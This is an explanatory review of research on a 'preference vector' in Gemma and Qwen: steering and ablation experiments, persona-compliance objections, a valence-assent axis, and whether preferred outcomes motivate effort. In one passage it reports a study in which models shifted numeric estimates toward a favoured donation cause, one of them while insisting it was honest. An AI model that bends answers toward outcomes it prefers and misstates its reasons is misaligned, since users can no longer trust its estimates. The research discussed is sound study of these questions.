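A push of 6% may be larger than it sounds. If Gemma's 5,376-dimensional activations favoured no direction, only about 1.4% of an activation's length (1/√5,376) would typically lie along any particular one, and the push would be more than four times that. This is a rough guide, because real activations do favour some directions. But steering may well put the model into states that ordinary text never produces. If so, it shows what the vector can do to a choice but gives less evidence of what the vector usually does.

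Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. On pairs of harmless tasks, nearly all of that effect came from subtracting the vector. Subtracting enough of it made Gemma always pick the other task, while adding it to a task made Gemma pick that task only slightly more often. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the Assistant already values most harmless tasks highly, which leaves little to add. Alternatively, subtraction might garble the task, so that the model avoids it. Results with the evil persona give some support to the first explanation. That persona places little value on harmless tasks, and under its prompt, adding the vector to one of them raised that task's share of choices above 70%.

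The exact percentages deserve some caution. Gilg and colleagues picked layer 23 using 50 pairs and measured the effect on 150 pairs sampled separately, but 38 of those contained a task from the first set. They also extended the range of c from 0.05 to 0.06 after looking at the larger set of results, and they describe the range as exploratory. These choices can exaggerate the percentages at the ends of the range, but they are very unlikely to produce an effect of this size on their own.

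Steering was much weaker in the project's early report. That experiment used 300 pairs on which Gemma did not already strongly favor one task, and steering at 3% strength changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points. The probe came from layer 31, whereas the later paper found that steering works mainly in layers 17 to 26. The layer therefore probably explains much of the difference, although the steering strength and the selection of pairs also differed.

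### Where the model reads the choice

The probe predicts utilities best at layer 32, nine layers after the point where steering works best. An experiment by Gilg and colleagues suggests why. They ran a pair of tasks in one order, copied the activations of the end-of-turn token, and pasted them into a run with the order reversed. If that token stores the choice, the model should switch to the other task.

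Pasting at a single layer changed almost none of the choices up to layer 24, more than half at layers 28 to 34, and almost none at layer 35. This suggests that Gemma first computes something about each task at that task's tokens, where steering can affect it, then stores the choice at the end-of-turn token, and that by layer 35 it has already used what is stored there.

Part of what the token stores is only the chosen task's position. In a smaller set of prompts, pasting activations at all layers changed the choice 84% of the time when both prompts contained the same tasks, and 31% of the time when the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks. With unrelated tasks, the activations must have carried something like "take the second one". Pasting also copies the whole activation vector, so it shows where the choice is stored, but not that the preference vector carries it.

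The argument has a small weakness, because the tests of reading and the test of steering were passed by related but different vectors. The harm gap that changed sign under the evil persona came from a probe at layer 32, whereas the steering used one fitted at layer 23. Gilg and colleagues treat the probes as versions of a single axis, but by their own measurements the directions settle only from about layer 26.

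### What happens without the vector

Steering shows that the vector can change a choice. Whether Gemma normally depends on it is a separate matter, which Gilg and colleagues tested by removing the vector. From every token's activations they subtracted whatever lay along it:

x′ = x − (x·u)u

Removing the direction left Gemma's choices unchanged in 98% to 99% of pairs, even at layer 23. Removing a random direction left only 75% to 96% unchanged. Gilg and colleagues think the model spreads the computation over enough directions to work without this one. They also acknowledge that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to affect choices.

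The result for random directions is odd, because adding a random direction had no effect. But removing a direction subtracts the activation's entire component along it, and the size of that component can differ greatly between directions, so the two removals may not have been equally large.

Other directions also carry information about changed preferences. Gilg and colleagues took the probe they had fitted after removing the preference vector and applied it under about twenty persona prompts. Its scores correlated with the personas' utilities almost as well as the original probe's scores did (median 0.55, compared with 0.58). They therefore do not claim that the model needs this particular vector.

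Steering barely changed Qwen's choices. In a pilot on ten pairs across six layers, the share of steered choices differed by at most 0.06 between positive and negative steering, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Raising c as far as 2.0 made little difference. Yet the probe at that layer predicted Qwen's utilities better than the steering probe predicted Gemma's (0.946 versus 0.874). Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and Gilg and colleagues point to other work in which steering was weaker in such models. Ten pairs is a small sample, but an effect as large as Gemma's would have been hard to miss. Qwen's preference vector may therefore track its utilities without driving its choices.

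### Is it compliance with the persona?

A direction can control choices without encoding how much the model likes anything. It might encode how well a task fits the persona prompt, which could also explain the change of sign under the Kross prompt. Gilg and colleagues give several replies to this objection.

The best evidence that the readout drives choice comes from steering characters against their prompts. Across six personas, the share of steered choices ranged from about 5% to about 95%. Gemma, playing Kross, chose the helpful task when the researchers applied the positive push to it. If the vector only made the model more obedient to its persona, a positive push should have favoured the harmful task wherever they applied it.

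This rules out a general obedience setting, but not a more local kind of compliance, in which the vector marks a particular task as the one the prompt calls for. Adding the vector to the helpful task would then make the model treat that task as what Kross is supposed to want, and the model would choose it out of obedience.

Gilg and colleagues also moved the Kross prompt to an earlier turn, followed by the reply "Understood," and put the task choice in a new message. Steering both tasks now moved the share from 10% to 90%, instead of from 6% to 94%, so the effect does not need the persona in the same message. But a model that had just said "Understood" would presumably keep following the earlier instruction.

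Prompts with conflicting preferences make a better test. A prompt that states a love of maths and a distaste for cheese does not determine how to treat a maths problem about cheese. The model has to resolve the conflict, and Gilg and colleagues argue that the probe tracks how it does so. But the correlation they report for these prompts also covers tasks that involve only the liked thing or only the disliked one, where the prompt leaves no doubt. Those easier tasks could account for much of the correlation.

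They also reply that they fitted the vector to the Assistant's choices with no persona prompt, so nothing in the fitting rewarded compliance with one. They call this an argument, not evidence, and concede that a compliance signal could still correlate with what the Assistant prefers. Their other reply is that the probe transferred to some extent to characters trained into Llama's weights, which had no persona prompt either, although these characters were still instructed to choose a task.

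Another result in the paper supports the objection. When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma throughout open-ended replies, the vector strengthened whatever character the model was playing. Under the Kross prompt, on questions that invited self-reflection, a blind judge's rating of evilness rose from 3.14 to 4.9. Without the prompt, it stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale. Strengthening the role would make Kross crueller, but it isn't obvious why making everything seem better to him would. On the other hand, under strong positive steering the default Assistant rated its willingness at 12 out of 10 and dismissed some work as beneath it, which is hard to call obedience.

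Gilg and colleagues conclude that the evidence weighs against simple compliance with a persona prompt. They do not claim to rule out every explanation based on following instructions, or the explanation that the vector makes a task salient, so that it stands out as the thing to respond to. Their random direction is a weak control for salience, because there is no particular reason to expect a random direction to make a task stand out. So the experiments are evidence of a signal, attached to a task, that makes the model more likely to do that task, but they don't establish whether the signal means "I would like this" or "this is the one to do".

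### Is it assent?

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones (a *d* of about 1.9 in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen), which is strange because it was fitted to choices between tasks.

One explanation is that the Assistant, trained to be honest, prefers saying true things. But the vector might instead encode assent, which includes both accepting a claim and agreeing to a task. Or it might encode what is fitting to say, which for the Assistant is usually the truth. The scores reversed when Gemma played a compulsive liar, which this last explanation accounts for particularly well.

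Lu, Song and Wang (2025) give the objection some independent support in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen2.5-14B a set of 175 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked for a verdict both as a choice between support and oppose and as a rating from 0 to 9. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most.

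At layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and positions along it correlated with the model's verdicts at 0.892. No other component came close. The direction was also similar in the two formats, with a correlation of 0.761.

Lu and colleagues next derived one axis from judgements of whether words were positive or negative, and another from judgements of simple facts, such as whether "a" comes before "b". The same items' positions along the old and new axes had a correlation of 0.964 for the words and 0.995 for the facts. Because "good" and "true" seemed to share a direction, they named it the Valence-Assent Axis. They found such an axis in eight models.

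Steering along the axis changed how the model classified the sentiment of news headlines. It also affected choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". When the model reasoned before answering, steering changed the reasoning too. For example, steering towards the false answer that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet produced the argument that "i" comes before "h".

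The correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two axes that both separate true statements from false ones will correlate highly, just as opposite changes after "adore" and "hate" did in the cheese example. These tasks also all ask for a favourable or unfavourable verdict, so the shared direction could represent the verdict the model is about to give, whatever led to it. Even "correct" and "incorrect" are verdicts as well as positive and negative words.

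That interpretation applies less easily to the preference vector, because Gilg and colleagues fitted it to messages that contain a single task and don't ask for a verdict. They mention the Valence-Assent Axis as closely related work. The two directions come from different models and different kinds of data, so we can only guess how much they overlap.

Separating true statements from false ones may not require anything specific to Gemma, since the text-encoder baseline was competitive with the preference vector at this task. Perhaps a probe trained on the utilities gives higher scores to text that sounds sensible, and true statements sound more sensible than false ones.

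For requests, assent and preference are hard to tell apart. Assenting to a task means being willing to do it, and a signal of willingness that guides the choice between two tasks meets Gilg and colleagues' definition of an evaluative representation. The assent objection therefore applies more to the name "preference" than to the finding. The name may describe only part of what the vector tracks, as with the "factuality" direction that reversed after the chakras conversation.

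### Preferred outcomes as incentives

People usually make an effort to get what they want, but a model that picks one option over another from a list has made no such effort. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the outcomes models prefer can motivate them to work harder.

Each model wrote an essay, a grant abstract, a technical incident report or a translation from Chinese for a writing competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund an outcome if the entry won, such as saving a number of people of some nationality. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own utility ranking in one version of the prompt, and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the two resulting entries, in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes.

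The 8,400 pairs came from 75 comparisons for each combination of seven models, four kinds of writing and four domains of outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also tested three other changes to the prompt. The table shows how often the judges preferred the first version named in each row, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
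| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort or none | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. The 95% interval for the average was 48.7% to 53.6%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain. A larger gap in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing an essay.

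The plea for effort easily beat the baseline, so the models were not already doing their best, yet the preferred outcomes did no better than that baseline (48.6%). The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they were not simply ignoring the prize, because the harmful outcomes in the same competition lowered the quality.

That last result also poses a problem for the conclusion. The models would presumably rank a harmful outcome low, so their worse work for a harmful prize looks like a preference affecting behaviour. But Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful outcomes because training had probably taught models to avoid them, and didn't use the models' own utilities. A trained aversion to assisting harm would explain the effect, though that aversion is arguably a preference too.

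People can have a real preference without putting in extra effort to satisfy it. A translator may hope that the fee goes to a children's hospital but translate equally well when it goes elsewhere, out of professional habit. Post-training could plausibly give a model the same habit.

Some other results agree with Zhou and Ackerman's. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences estimated from standard one-off decisions with those inferred from strategic games. The one-off decisions suggested more concern for the partner's payoff and for the environment than the games did.

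Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the other side in *Value Leakage*. They asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates depended on which side of the threshold benefited the good cause. In one example, the donation would go to the good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and repeatedly revised its estimate until it reached 36 million, while insisting that it was being honest.

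In another of their tests, models had to pick at random between two leisure activities for a user. GPT and Gemini models, and some Claude models, tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred in a separate conversation. In an exploratory experiment, which comes closest to the question of incentives, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

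These findings do not directly contradict the competition results. Shifting an uncertain estimate is easier than writing a better essay, and the contrast between a good and a bad cause is cruder than the contrast between two positions in a model's own ranking. Betley and colleagues also tested frontier models, which Zhou and Ackerman left out because of the cost. But the findings make it hard to maintain that preferences never affect behaviour outside a choice between options.

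The competition also does not test the preferences that Gilg and colleagues measured. Their utilities are for tasks that the model then carries out, so each choice already includes some action. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to that case, since it compares the motivation models report for a task with the tasks they choose. But a model may report high motivation for a task because it expects to do it well, in which case the report reflects expected success.

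### Desire and welfare

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the states people call desires include preferring mangoes to peaches and having world conquest as a goal, and philosophers disagree about whether such states are all of one kind. Gemma's choices between tasks resemble the preference for mangoes, whereas the competition was meant to find something closer to a goal.

*Desire in AI*, a chapter by Patrick Butlin, a philosopher who supervised the preference-vector study, considers arguments for and against the idea that AI systems could have desires. Its abstract on PhilPeople says the idea is worth taking seriously because chatbots seem to express desires, and because many AI systems undergo reinforcement learning, which resembles forms of learning associated with desire in people and animals. The project's early report draws on the chapter for the view that desires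 are evaluative representations that drive behaviour, perhaps with further properties. By that standard, the steering in Gemma supplies part of what a desire requires, and the dispute is over how much more behaviour the representation would have to drive.

In slides for a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin is stricter about when a state evaluates something, that is, represents it as good or bad. A possible input condition is that the state tracks how good the thing is. The output condition is that the state motivates a fitting action, such as continuing what feels good or moving away from a threatening snake. If past conditioning merely makes someone turn left at a junction, the state that causes the turn does not evaluate anything.

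He also separates valenced experiences, which feel good or bad, from feelings of motivation, such as being drawn to an action not yet taken. Valenced experiences typically concern something present or imagined, and they feed into further thought instead of directly causing an action. Butlin gives the example of a game-playing network that outputs the values of its possible moves. He considers these values more like feelings of motivation because they come at the end of the evaluation.

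The preference vector falls between these descriptions. It scores tasks the model has yet to do, which suggests motivation. But steering acts on the task tokens before the model forms its choice, so the signal can be an input to further processing. Butlin mentions the study briefly and thinks its results come more from persona modelling than from reinforcement learning after the initial training.

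Gilg and colleagues looked for evaluative representations partly because some theories of consciousness hold that these are necessary, but not sufficient, for valenced experience. They state that their experiments do not test consciousness or welfare, and they do not take the results to show that language models can feel anything. They suggest that a being whose life can go well or badly needs broadly consistent preferences. Since a model's preferences change with the character it plays, they think a persona is a more likely candidate for such a being than the model itself.

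Zhou and Ackerman are more sceptical. In people, the preferences that motivate effort also come with feelings, so they suggest that when a model's preferences don't motivate effort, the feelings may be missing too. They tested only preferences for distant outcomes in a writing competition, so this inference does not extend to a model's preferences among tasks.
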